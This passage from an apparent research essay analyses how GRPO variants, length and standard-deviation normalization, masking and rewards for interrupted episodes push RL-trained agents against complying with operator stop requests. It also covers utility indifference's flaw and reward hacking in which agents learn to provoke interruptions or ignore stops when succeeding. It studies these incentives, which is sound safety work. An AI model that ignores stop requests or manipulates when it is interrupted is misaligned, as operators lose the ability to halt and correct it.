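For groups of eight, the bracketed term varies by task between 0.95 and 1. Correcting the baseline this way would therefore introduce a small distortion that the supposedly biased version doesn't have.

Yang and colleagues propose a different correction, HA-DW, which compares each group's mean reward with a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. In groups below that estimate, it strengthens the advantages of successes and weakens those of failures. In groups above the estimate, it does the opposite. Adding HA-DW to DAPO raised the average mathematics score from 46.8 to 49.5 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 50.7 to 53.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Gan and colleagues use a simpler rule that doubles the advantage of every success in a group where fewer than half the answers are correct. It raised DAPO's average from 34.6 to 39.6 for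 the 4B model and from 41.5 to 46.9 for the 8B model, though they chose the factor of two by comparing scores on the benchmarks they reported.

These gains suggest that extra weight on rare successes helps in mathematics, even though it doesn't correct an error in the expected update. After a stop request, the rare success comes from an agent that ignored the request. Suppose one agent in a group ignores it and seven comply, and the overall compliance rate is 90 percent. With a running estimate of 0.5 and a scaling constant of 1, HA-DW pushes compliance down 38 percent harder than GRPO does. The rule from Gan and colleagues pushes it down 90 percent harder than GRPO.

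### Sampling the same task until the outcomes differ

Dynamic sampling moves on to another task when a group has equal rewards, whereas Reinforce-Ada, from Xiong and colleagues, samples more attempts at the same task. One version continues until it has a set number of correct answers, and another until it has enough of both correct and incorrect ones. In their main experiments, both versions sampled at most 32 attempts per task and trained on four of them, two successes and two failures where possible.

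Ordinary training maximizes the average of p, the success rate on each task, whereas Reinforce-Ada aims to maximize the average of log p. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so a task with a 1 percent success rate gets a hundred times the weight it would otherwise have. Extra sampling can supply that weight because a model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one success. Reinforce-Ada loses this effect when it cuts the sample back to four attempts, so it restores the weight by multiplying the update by one over the measured success rate.

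There is a good case for the search in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5 percent of a set of problems on a single attempt, but 81.3 percent at least once in 256 attempts. Many all-wrong groups are therefore bad luck rather than a sign that the problem is beyond the model. This model's average score was 47.6 with the balanced version of Reinforce-Ada, 45.9 with DAPO and 45.3 with GRPO. On a training set restricted to harder problems, Reinforce-Ada's lead over GRPO grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points. However, each training step took 2.8 times as long as with GRPO, or 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model.

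Xiong and colleagues argue that DAPO, by contrast, biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, because it discards groups from problems the model nearly always solves or fails. But GRPO learns nothing from those groups either, so by the common-factor argument DAPO is no more biased toward medium problems than GRPO. They also report that DAPO lowered accuracy on easy problems from 61.5 to 55.8 percent, while GRPO raised it to 68.7 percent. That comparison covers only 63 problems, and the expected update does not explain the difference.

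For stop requests, the change of objective matters far more than the filter. With p = (1 − c)s, the gradient of log p with respect to compliance c is −1/(1 − c), whose magnitude grows without limit as c approaches 1. The table shows the push on the logit that controls compliance when an agent that carries on succeeds 80 percent of the time (s = 0.8).

| Compliance rate | Maximizing p | Maximizing log p |
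|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.072 | −0.90 |
| 99% | −0.0079 | −0.99 |

Dynamic sampling does not change the pattern under the ordinary objective. Under the log objective, the pressure grows as compliance rises, and at 99 percent compliance it is 125 times as strong. As with AERO, the extra sampling searches for the one agent in 125 that ignored the request and finished the repair.

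The cap of 32 attempts limits this effect. At 99 percent compliance, 32 attempts include a success 23 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for eight attempts and 3 percent for four. When the search finds exactly one success in 32, the measured success rate is 1/32, so the method multiplies the update by 32 rather than 125. The agent that ignored the request then gets an effective advantage of +31, and each compliant agent in the training group gets −1. Under GRPO, an agent in a group of eight can get an advantage of at most +2.65.

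The balanced version also searches for failures when they are scarce. If a model has come to ignore most stop requests and usually finishes its tasks, the method keeps sampling until it finds some failures. The rare agents that still comply are among them, so they enter the training group as negative examples.

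## Removing the standard-deviation and length terms

Dynamic sampling changes which groups reach the update but leaves GRPO's formula as it is. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that two divisions in the formula bias training, and they removed both. They called their version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

The first division, by the group's standard deviation, gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, because rewards on those tasks vary little. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. The second division is by length. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each episode, so a token counts for more in a short episode than in a long one. This favors short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones, since a long wrong answer spreads the same penalty over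 more tokens.

Without these divisions, the average update is unbiased in the sense that it follows the gradient of the average reward, up to a constant factor. But stopping when asked still earns zero reward, so the update still pushes against compliance. Removing the divisions changes the size of that pressure but not its direction. The claims about stop requests below come from the formulas, since none of the training runs included such requests.

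### The leave-one-out baseline

Dr. GRPO's advantage is the episode's reward minus the group mean. An older method, RLOO, uses the leave-one-out advantage, which subtracts the average reward of the other episodes instead. Dr. GRPO's advantage is (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* calls the group-mean version biased because of that factor, but a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

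Without the standard-deviation term, a zero-reward episode in a group of eight gets an advantage of −0.125 if one other episode succeeds, −0.5 if four do and −0.875 if all seven do. Under GRPO, the corresponding advantages are −0.38, −1 and −2.65. The penalty never reaches −1, however large the group. If only one of 64 episodes gets zero reward, its advantage is −0.98 instead of −7.94.

Without the division by the standard deviation, an interrupted episode with seven successful siblings still gets seven times the penalty of one with a single successful sibling, because the standard deviation is the same in both groups. A power failure therefore still brings a larger penalty late in training than early on.

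### The expected update

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, found a compact way to compare the two methods. Let u₊ be the average gradient of the log probability over a group's successes, and u₋ the same average over its zeros. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update averaged over the group is

$$g_{\text{GRPO}} \;=\; \sigma\,(u_+-u_-) \qquad\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} \;=\; \sigma^2\,(u_+-u_-)$$

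where σ is the group's standard deviation. So σ, which GRPO puts in the denominator of the advantage, turns out to set the size of the whole update.

The average over many groups follows in two steps. A random success has an average log-probability gradient of ∇q/q, and a random failure has −∇q/(1 − q). The difference between them is ∇q/(q(1 − q)), whatever the number of successes in the group. The average of σ² is (G − 1)/G times q(1 − q). Therefore

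$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{GRPO}}] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{q(1-q)}\,\nabla q \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}] \;=\; \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla q$$

with

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

For groups of eight, GRPO multiplies ∇q by a factor that rises from 1.86 at q = 0.5 to 2.65 as q approaches 0 or 1, while Dr. GRPO multiplies it by 0.875 at every q.

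This is consistent with the identity, by which an evenly split group produces the largest GRPO update. If u₊ − u₋ is the same, a group with four successes out of eight moves the model 1.5 times as far as a group with one success under GRPO, and 2.3 times as far under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between split and lopsided groups, which gives the lopsided ones more relative weight.

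Tasks on which the agent almost always complies with a stop request have this same imbalance. Since q = (1 − c)s, the success rate q falls by s per unit increase in compliance c, and the factors above multiply this pressure of −s. The table assumes that s = 0.8 and that all eight attempts in each group receive the request.

| Compliance rate | Success rate q | GRPO factor | Pressure on compliance, GRPO | Pressure on compliance, Dr. GRPO |
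|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.88 | −1.51 | −0.70 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 2.38 | −1.91 | −0.70 |
| 99% | 0.008 | 2.62 | −2.09 | −0.70 |

At 99 percent compliance, Dr. GRPO nominally removes two-thirds of the pressure, but most of this is rescaling. The update on an ordinary task with even odds also shrinks by more than half, and an optimizer like AdamW largely cancels a factor that all tasks share. The lasting reduction is about 29 percent and comes from the change in relative weight, since GRPO gives the stop-request task 1.41 times the weight of the even-odds task, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally.

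As group size grows, GRPO's factor tends to 1/√(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. In that limit, GRPO effectively maximizes 2 arcsin √q instead of q. Both functions increase with q, and q falls as compliance rises, so both objectives favor less compliance.

### How much the division matters in practice

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each over 64 attempts. In the limit of large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent receive 13.9 percent of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 14.3 and 17.0 percent, because many groups on these problems have equal rewards and cause no update.

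The simulation replaced the language model with 6,000 separate problems, each with a single adjustable number for its success rate. After 150 steps, the problems that started in the hardest quarter had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Some of that difference may come from larger updates, since GRPO's factor is more than twice Dr. GRPO's on every problem. If the hard problem is a task on which the agent nearly always stops when told to, the same extra weight would teach it to carry on instead.

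*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a review of these methods, describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing gradient variance.

### A standard deviation for the whole batch

A compromise keeps the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested it on the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, training on easy and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each. Their accuracy curves favored the batch-wide standard deviation over the group's own. (In the *Magistral* comparison, the choice made no significant difference.)

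A batch-wide divisor is the same for every task, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction, as *ViRA* (2026) points out. Stop-request tasks then have the same relative weight as under Dr. GRPO. If half the episodes in the batch succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the three penalties for a zero-reward episode double to −0.25, −1 and −1.75.

The divisor can become very small when the model succeeds at nearly everything. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that rewards on easy problems soon became almost uniform, and dividing by their standard deviation destabilized training. Removing the division helped on those problems and made little difference on hard ones. Their test used the standard deviation of the whole batch, which can be much smaller than that of a single group. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of eight that contains both successes and failures has a standard deviation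 of at least 0.33, while a batch where 99 percent of episodes succeed has one of 0.1. With that batch-level divisor, an episode that loses power and is the only failure in its group would get −8.8, more than three times its penalty under GRPO.

### Dividing by length

Suppose six of eight attempts at the date repair succeed. Of the other two agents, one complies with a stop request after writing 200 tokens, and the other writes 2,000 tokens and submits a broken patch. Both episodes get zero reward and therefore the same advantage, but the original GRPO loss divides the first by 200 and the second by 2,000, so each token of the compliant episode is penalized ten times as much. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) derives that, in general, the per-token penalties differ by the ratio of the lengths, and that Dr. GRPO makes them equal.

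This affects the decision to stop, which may occupy only a few tokens. The pressure on compliance consists of −b through episodes that complied and −(s − b) through the others. If the first kind has T_c tokens and the second T_o, dividing by length turns the total into

$$-\frac{b}{T_c}-\frac{s-b}{T_o} \;=\; -\frac{1}{T_o}\left[\,s+b\left(\frac{T_o}{T_c}-1\right)\right]$$

The s in the bracket is the pressure from the objective itself. The other term comes from dividing by length, and it is positive whenever complying is quicker than continuing.

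With s = 0.8 and lengths of 200 and 2,000 tokens, the bracket is 1.52 when all eight attempts receive the request at 90 percent compliance (b = 0.08). When only one attempt receives it and b = 0.8, the bracket is 8. A constant divisor of 2,000 would give 0.8 in both cases. (These figures leave out the standard deviation and the factor of 7/8.)

The case where the agent can't finish the task anyway (s = 0) isolates the bias. Stopping and carrying on both earn zero reward, so Dr. GRPO favors neither. The original GRPO loss still pushes against compliance, with a strength of 7.2 if the agent's siblings succeed 80 percent of the time, because it penalizes a slow failure less per token than a prompt stop. A compliant agent could reduce the penalty by writing a long handover note, which an operator who asks it to stop is unlikely to want.

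The length term also spoils the reassuring result about power failures. Their penalties cancel on average only if the multiplier on an episode's tokens doesn't depend on those tokens. Its length does. By an identity in Schwab (2026), *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, the average update from episodes that a random failure ended is

$$-\,b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

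where T is the number of tokens the agent had written by then. This pushes 1/T down and T up. Suppose power always fails at the twentieth turn, by which time a terse agent has written 1,000 tokens and a wordy one 2,000. Each token of the terse episode takes twice the penalty, so the model drifts toward wordiness even though its style had nothing to do with the failure. With a constant divisor the gradient above is zero and the penalties cancel again.

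### Per-episode, per-token and constant divisors

DAPO sums the loss over all tokens and divides by the number of tokens, while Dr. GRPO divides the sum by a constant such as the maximum length. The table compares the penalties for the agent that stopped after 200 tokens and the one that failed after 2,000.

| Divisor | Penalty per token, stopped to failed | Penalty for the whole episode, stopped to failed |
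|---|---|---|
| The episode's own length (original GRPO) | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| A constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

The last two differ slightly because the token total depends on how much the model wrote. If the other seven episodes have 2,000 tokens each, the early stop lowers the group's total from 16,000 to 14,200, and every token in the group gets 13 percent more weight. Counting tokens over a large batch reduces the effect.

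Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that per-token averaging gives more weight to whichever side, successes or failures, has the longer episodes. If successes are longer on average, positive advantages outweigh negative ones, even though GRPO's advantages sum to zero across episodes. *Cliff* (2026) finds that GRPO therefore encourages longer outputs exactly when successes are longer than failures. Episodes that stop promptly when interrupted are short and earn zero, so they lower the average length of failures. In the example, the successes might average 2,000 tokens, while the two zeros average 1,100. However, dividing by a constant has the same effect, which is part of the true gradient because longer episodes in this group do earn more.

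Huang and colleagues propose a balanced rule that averages over the tokens of the successes and of the failures separately, then weights each side by its number of episodes. They compared it with per-episode and per-token averaging on two Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems, with groups of 16. The balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations, but the highest peak in only two. For Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO's training problems, final accuracy was 47.0 percent with the balanced rule, 44.8 with per-episode averaging and 43.6 with per-token averaging.

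When an agent stops early on request, the balanced rule can bring back the original GRPO loss's heavier per-token penalty on short failures. If the only zero-reward episode in a group of eight stopped after 200 tokens, its side of the average contains only those tokens, so each has ten times the weight it would have in a 2,000-token failure.

### What Dr. GRPO did to wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. They report that wrong answers on five benchmarks were "substantially" shorter with Dr. GRPO, at similar accuracy, but give no figure for the difference in length.

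The result fits their account of the length bias, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Wrong answers can also be longer than correct ones without this bias. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model without this kind of training, averaged 1,039 characters for wrong answers and 621 for correct ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that harder questions require more reasoning and also lead to more mistakes.

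They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training text has the same fixed length, so averaging over that length does no harm.

### Unbiased or neutral to length

Multiplying an episode's update by a weight w that depends on its length changes the average update from ∇E[r] to

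$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[w\,r]\;-\;b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[w]$$

This follows the true gradient for every policy only if w is the same at every length. But with a constant w, an episode of 2,000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as one of 200. In general, then, an update can't be unbiased and also give short and long episodes equal influence. A July 2026 paper by Ding and colleagues studies this conflict across classes of policies.

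Schwab, discussing that paper, notes that a biased update can still improve the model, and works out when it doesn't. In his example, an agent has a 10 percent chance of failing after 100 steps, a 10 percent chance of succeeding in one step and an 80 percent chance of succeeding in 100 steps. Dividing by length gives the one-step success a hundred times the weight of the others. Its probability rises, but mostly at the expense of the long successes, and the failure rate goes up. This happens only if the long successes are at least 33 times as long as the short one. In a larger simulation, training with the length division first lost reward, then recovered and overtook training without it.

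Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the size of the update on any one task, but dividing by length can reverse the direction of the whole update. In the ordinary case, where complying takes no more tokens than failing, the update still pushes against compliance under any of the three divisors.

Developers of agents have practical reasons to keep the length division anyway. *EviRover* (2026) argues that per-token averaging suits agents poorly, because repeated searches and failed attempts lengthen an episode and so increase its influence on the update. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that per-token averaging became unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures, and recommends averaging within each episode first. *Tricks or Traps?* found that per-token averaging worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, but per-episode averaging worked better on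 most datasets for the version trained to follow instructions. An agent that complies with stop requests has usually had such training, so this finding would lead its developer to choose per-episode averaging, which penalizes a prompt stop most heavily.

### Library settings

Training libraries now offer most of these choices, but their defaults differ. Hugging Face's library divides by the group's standard deviation unless the developer sets `scale_rewards` to `False` or `"batch"`. Its default loss uses DAPO's per-token average, and `loss_type="dr_grpo"` selects the constant divisor. A developer who changes only the loss type still divides by the group's standard deviation, so the difficulty bias remains. Swift's standard GRPO loss, as described in *Loss Types*, averages within each episode.

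The AReaL library's guide, *grpo series*, lists settings for Dr. GRPO, leave-one-out baselines, and the group mean with a batch-wide standard deviation. But its row for GRPO uses the batch for both the mean and the standard deviation. Those settings match the basic version of *REINFORCE++*, which can penalize compliance even when every agent in a group complies.

The recipe in verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* turns off the standard deviation, switches to a constant divisor and disables the KL penalty. A developer who follows it loses any protection that the KL penalty gave to compliance.

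## Masking, neutral rewards and explicit penalties for interrupted episodes

Changing the normalization does not change the reward, so an agent that stops when asked still earns zero. A developer can instead leave the interrupted episode out of the update or give it a different reward. Some of these changes remove the pressure against compliance, while others leave most of it in place or increase it.

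### One group under six rules

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the date repair. Four end with a working patch, two with a broken patch and two with an interruption.

Masking an episode means leaving its tokens out of the training loss, so it causes no update of its own. The developer can mask the two interrupted episodes after computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so that their zeros still count toward both, or before, so that GRPO compares only the other six. The remaining options keep the interrupted episodes in the update and change their reward.

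| Treatment of the interrupted episodes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each interrupted episode | Push on the compliance logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Reward 0, masked after the group statistics | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Masked before the group statistics | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward of the other six (2/3) | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 | 0 |
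| Reward −1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | −0.38 |
| Reward 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The last column gives the average update per episode to the logit that controls compliance, before multiplying by the step size. It assumes that all eight agents received a stop request, that two complied, and that the compliance rate is 25 percent.

A short formula explains the rows that change the reward. If an agent that complies earns R, the average reward is cR + (1 − c)s, and each unit of compliance changes it by

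$$R - s$$

With R = 0, this is the pressure of −s derived earlier. A penalty of R = −1 strengthens it to −(1 + s), a reward of R = s removes it, and any higher reward favors compliance. Masking assigns no R, so its effect must come from the advantages that remain.

### Masking after the group statistics

Without masking, the advantages in the first row add up to zero. The four successes get +4 in total, the two failures −2 and the two interrupted episodes −2. Masking the interrupted episodes removes their −2, so the other six total +2. All six agents read the request and carried on, so the tokens in which they decided to carry on become more likely overall. No complying episode is left to counteract this, and compliance falls at a quarter of the unmasked rate.

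If all six agents had succeeded, each would have an advantage of +0.58 after masking, and no episode in the group would have a negative advantage.

The remaining pressure depends on the compliance rate. Episodes that carry on contribute −(s − b) to it, and when every attempt receives the request, the baseline b is (1 − c)s. Masking the others therefore leaves

$$-\big[\,s-(1-c)\,s\,\big] \;=\; -\,c\,s$$

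which is a fraction c of the original pressure. At 90 percent compliance, masking removes only a tenth of it, so the models that comply most gain the least protection. If only one of the eight attempts receives the request, however, the other seven run undisturbed and b equals s. The remaining pressure is then zero, and masking after the statistics works as intended.

For power failures that have nothing to do with the agent's behavior, this kind of masking is harmless and useful. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a study of training robot-control models with GRPO, states that removing part of an update preserves the expected update and doesn't make it noisier if the removed part averages zero given everything the trainer keeps. A power failure that always strikes at the twentieth turn meets this condition because the penalties it causes cancel on average. Compliance with a stop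 request doesn't meet it, because the discarded episodes helped push the policy consistently in one direction.

The same study still divides by the original token count when it masks, because dividing by only the unmasked tokens would enlarge every remaining term. In the group of eight, with episodes of equal length, the smaller denominator would make the update from the six unmasked episodes a third larger.

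### Masking before the group statistics

If the trainer removes the interrupted episodes before computing advantages, the mean of the remaining six rewards is 2/3. The four successes get a total advantage of +2.83 and the two failures get −2.83. The update makes the successful episodes more likely and the failed ones less likely, but because the totals cancel, it gives no net encouragement or discouragement to carrying on, which all six episodes share.

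This holds for any number of successes among the agents that carried on, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero over the episodes it compares. If only one agent carries on, there is no other episode to compare it with, so it causes no update. At 99 percent compliance, fewer than three in a thousand groups of eight contain at least two agents that carry on, so stop-request tasks contribute almost nothing to training.

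Masking beforehand also removes the pressure to hurry that random power failures create. In the earlier example, giving interrupted attempts zero reward favored the quick patch over the careful repair. If only finished attempts count, the careful repair is better because it works more often.

Neutral treatment doesn't train a model to comply with stop requests, though, so a model that ignores half of them at the start of training will, on average, still ignore half at the end.

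### Neutral payments and utility indifference

Trainers can also neutralize interrupted episodes by assigning each one the average reward of its uninterrupted siblings, which is 2/3 in this group. The interrupted episodes are then at the group mean and get an advantage of zero. The other advantages are 15 percent larger than with masking them before computing advantages, because the two extra rewards at the mean reduce the standard deviation. Without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the two methods give identical advantages.

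This reward resembles a proposal by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong that predates language-model agents. He suggested making an agent indifferent to its off switch by compensating it for whatever it would lose if someone pressed the switch. An agent that expects the same utility either way has no reason to prevent the shutdown. Nate Soares, Armstrong and co-authors analyzed this idea, called utility indifference, in *Corrigibility* (2015).

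They also described a weakness. If the compensation equals what the agent would expect in the cases where nobody presses the switch, the agent can gain by having someone press it whenever things go badly. The bad outcomes then drop out of the average that sets the compensation.

The sibling payment has the same flaw. Suppose half the stop requests reach an agent whose repair is going well, with a 90 percent chance of success, and half reach one that is stuck, with a 30 percent chance. If both comply equally often, the agents that carry on average 0.6, and that is what a stopped agent receives. For an agent in situation x, with a chance of success s_x, the pressure on compliance is

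$$b - s_x$$

where b is the average reward of the siblings that carried on. This is −0.3 for the agent that is doing well and +0.3 for the one that is stuck. The two cancel, so average compliance doesn't change at first, but the agent learns to comply when it expects to fail and to ignore the request when it expects to succeed. An operator who wants to take over a repair that is going well would get the least cooperation.

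If the agent can influence whether anyone interrupts it, training also favors actions that provoke an interruption, such as writing an alarming progress report, because the stuck agent would gain 0.3 by being stopped. Masking beforehand has the same effect, because a failed repair gets −1.41 and a masked one gets 0.

Setting each agent's reward for complying to its chance of success at the moment of the request, s_x, would remove this incentive. The agent that is doing well would receive 0.9 and the stuck one 0.3, so neither would gain or lose by complying. But the developer would need to estimate those chances. PPO has a value model meant for this kind of estimate, which GRPO removes. A developer could also continue several copies of the interrupted episode in a sandbox and use their success rate, though this would require running more episodes.

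### A reward that depends on siblings

A reward based on the siblings' results also breaks an assumption in the usual argument for subtracting the group mean, which is that an episode doesn't affect its siblings' rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens without this assumption in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Their main examples are diversity bonuses, which give an answer a higher reward if the other answers in its group are different.

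For each episode y, they separate the reward it can expect for itself, own(y), from the total that its siblings can expect given y, ext(y). If the reward treats all siblings alike, GRPO without the standard deviation updates the model as though the value of the episode were

$$\text{own}(y)\;-\;\frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

Training to increase the group's average reward would require a weight of +1 on the second term. GRPO gives it a small negative weight, so an episode receives less credit when it helps the other episodes in its group.

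The effect can be large. Gao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for matching the spread of human answers to opinion-survey questions. With two attempts per question, GRPO pushed the model toward the majority answer and increased its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each episode with what it adds to the group. It reduced the error to 0.08.

For interrupted episodes, the distortion is usually smaller. In the group of eight, an agent that turns a failure into a success adds 1 to its own reward. It also adds 1/6 to the payment of each interrupted sibling, or 1/3 in total. The group's average reward would call for counting this success as 1.33, but GRPO counts it as

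$$1-\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{3} \;\approx\; 0.95$$

The distortion is greatest when seven of the eight agents in a group stop and one carries on. The seven each receive the eighth's reward, so all the rewards are the same and GRPO gets no learning signal from the group.

If every agent has the same chance of success, none of this changes the average pressure on compliance. Complying and carrying on then give the agent the same expected reward, and neither changes its siblings' expected rewards. If some agents are stuck, Team-GRPO wouldn't remove their incentive to be stopped. Stopping an agent that would probably fail removes its result from the average, which raises the reward of every other stopped agent, and Team-GRPO credits the agent for that increase too. Basing the reward for stopped agents on the model's success rate in earlier groups would avoid the dependence on siblings, but the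 reward would lag behind as the model improves.

### Replacing 0 with −1

A developer who wants agents to finish within their limits might give interrupted episodes −1 instead of 0. Whether this has any effect depends on how many different rewards the group contains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, a project that trained models to imitate online shoppers, proved that under GRPO the choice between 0 and −1 for a failure makes no difference. Replace every reward r with ur + v, where u is positive. The group mean μ becomes uμ + v and the standard deviation σ becomes uσ, so

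$$\frac{(u r+v)-(u\mu+v)}{u\sigma} \;=\; \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Changing rewards of 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 replaces each reward r with ur + v, where u = 2 and v = −1. In their example, when one of four attempts succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58 under both schemes. Without the division by the standard deviation, the change would double every advantage but not change its sign.

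If six agents succeed and two are interrupted, with no other failures, a penalty of −1 has no effect, because the interrupted episodes get an advantage of −1.73 whether their reward is 0, −1 or −100.

Zhang and colleagues say the result holds "provided the relative ranking of rewards is preserved", but that condition is sufficient only when rewards take two values, not three. In the group with four successes, two failures and two interruptions, lowering the interrupted reward from −1 to −3 preserves the ranking. However, the advantages for successes, failures and interruptions change from 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51 to 0.76, +0.15 and −1.68. The mean reward has fallen below zero, so GRPO now reinforces broken patches. No penalty in this group can push an interrupted episode's advantage below −1.73, but a large enough one gives failures almost the same advantage as successes.

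The restriction matters for *Shop-R1* itself. Its model earns 0.5 for correctly formatted output, more for choosing the right type of action, and still more for getting the action's details right, while badly formatted output earns 0. Giving only the badly formatted output a negative reward would therefore change the advantages in most groups.

An explicit penalty also creates a training signal in groups that had none. If six agents submit broken patches and two comply with a stop request, all eight episodes earn zero and the group produces no update. If the interrupted episodes earn −1 instead, each broken patch gets an advantage of +0.58 and each compliant episode gets −1.73. The agent would learn to ignore the stop request even though it had no chance of finishing the repair. As with the tiny bonus for brevity, a penalty of −0.001 would have the same effect.

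Masking doesn't fully cancel a penalty. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents to use tools, gives incomplete episodes a reward of −α and includes them in the group statistics, but masks them from the loss. This is meant to stop them from destabilizing the update directly while still letting them affect the comparison. With α = 1 in the group of eight, the other six episodes would have a total advantage of about +3.0, compared with +2 when the masked episodes earn 0. If the same rule applied to stop requests, the penalty would strengthen the incentive to carry on by about half, even with the penalized episodes masked.

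### Full reward for stopping

Giving a compliant agent a reward of 1 reverses the incentive. With s = 0.8, each unit of compliance adds 0.2 to the average reward instead of subtracting 0.8. The incentive to comply is strongest for an agent that would have failed and disappears for one that is certain to succeed, since that agent receives 1 either way.

The reward reinforces compliance only when another agent in the group ignores the request and fails. If all eight agents comply, they all earn 1 and GRPO makes no update, just as when they all earn 0. The rewards are also equal if seven comply and the eighth carries on and succeeds. If the eighth carries on and fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38.

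Full reward also increases the benefit of being stopped. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success would gain 0.7 by provoking a stop request, compared with 0.3 under the sibling payment. Full reward is even less suitable for forced interruptions, because an agent could earn it by doing nothing until the power failed. A developer could reduce the problem by rewarding only stop requests that arrive on a schedule the agent can't influence.

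*Shop-R1* addresses a similar incentive problem. Its model predicts a shopper's next action, which can be to end the session. That action is easy to predict correctly because, unlike a click or a search, it has no details to fill in. Zhang and colleagues worried that the model would keep choosing it to collect easy rewards, so they increased the reward for getting the harder actions right. Ending a simulated session isn't the same as obeying an operator, but in both cases the reward for stopping has to depend on whether stopping was right.

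### Masking cut-off mathematics answers

The experiments below test masking on answers and episodes that hit a limit on length, time or number of turns, and none included stop requests. These limits resemble stop requests in one respect, since in both cases the model's behavior affects whether an episode ends with zero reward.

In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues added masking to plain GRPO before making any other change, so its effect can be compared directly with GRPO. Their trainer had been giving answers that reached the length limit the same −1 as wrong answers, so it could penalize sound reasoning for being long. Masking those answers made training more stable and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 percent. The gain equals about two of the test's 30 problems, although each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

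A penalty added later grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit and reaches −1 at the limit. A wrong answer that reaches the limit would earn −2, which creates a third reward value. In a group of eight, the advantages before any masking would be 0.96 for four correct answers, −0.58 for two ordinary wrong ones and −1.35 for two cut-off ones.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative comparison in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 16 answers per problem, and compared no masking with masking before or after computing the group statistics. In a similar run without masking, the limit cut off about 40 percent of answers at the start. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more answers finished in time, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply.

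They explain this by writing training accuracy as the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. Without masking, training can raise either factor. Masking should focus training on the accuracy of finished answers.

| | Share of answers cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
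| Masked after the statistics | Between the other two | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masked before the statistics | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

The order of these results fits the formulas above. If cut-off answers take the place of compliant episodes, masking them after computing the statistics leaves part of the pressure to finish. The fraction left equals the share of answers that are cut off, which is 40 percent at the start of such a run. Masking them before computing the statistics leaves no pressure on average.

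That alone would predict a constant share of cut-off answers under masking beforehand, but the share rose. He et al. call this a form of reward hacking. One possible explanation is that a failing agent has an incentive to be stopped. On a problem the model is likely to get wrong, finishing brings a negative advantage, while running into the limit brings an advantage of zero. Training can therefore favor running into the limit even if the model doesn't plan to do so. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but its result is the closest observed parallel to the weakness of utility indifference.

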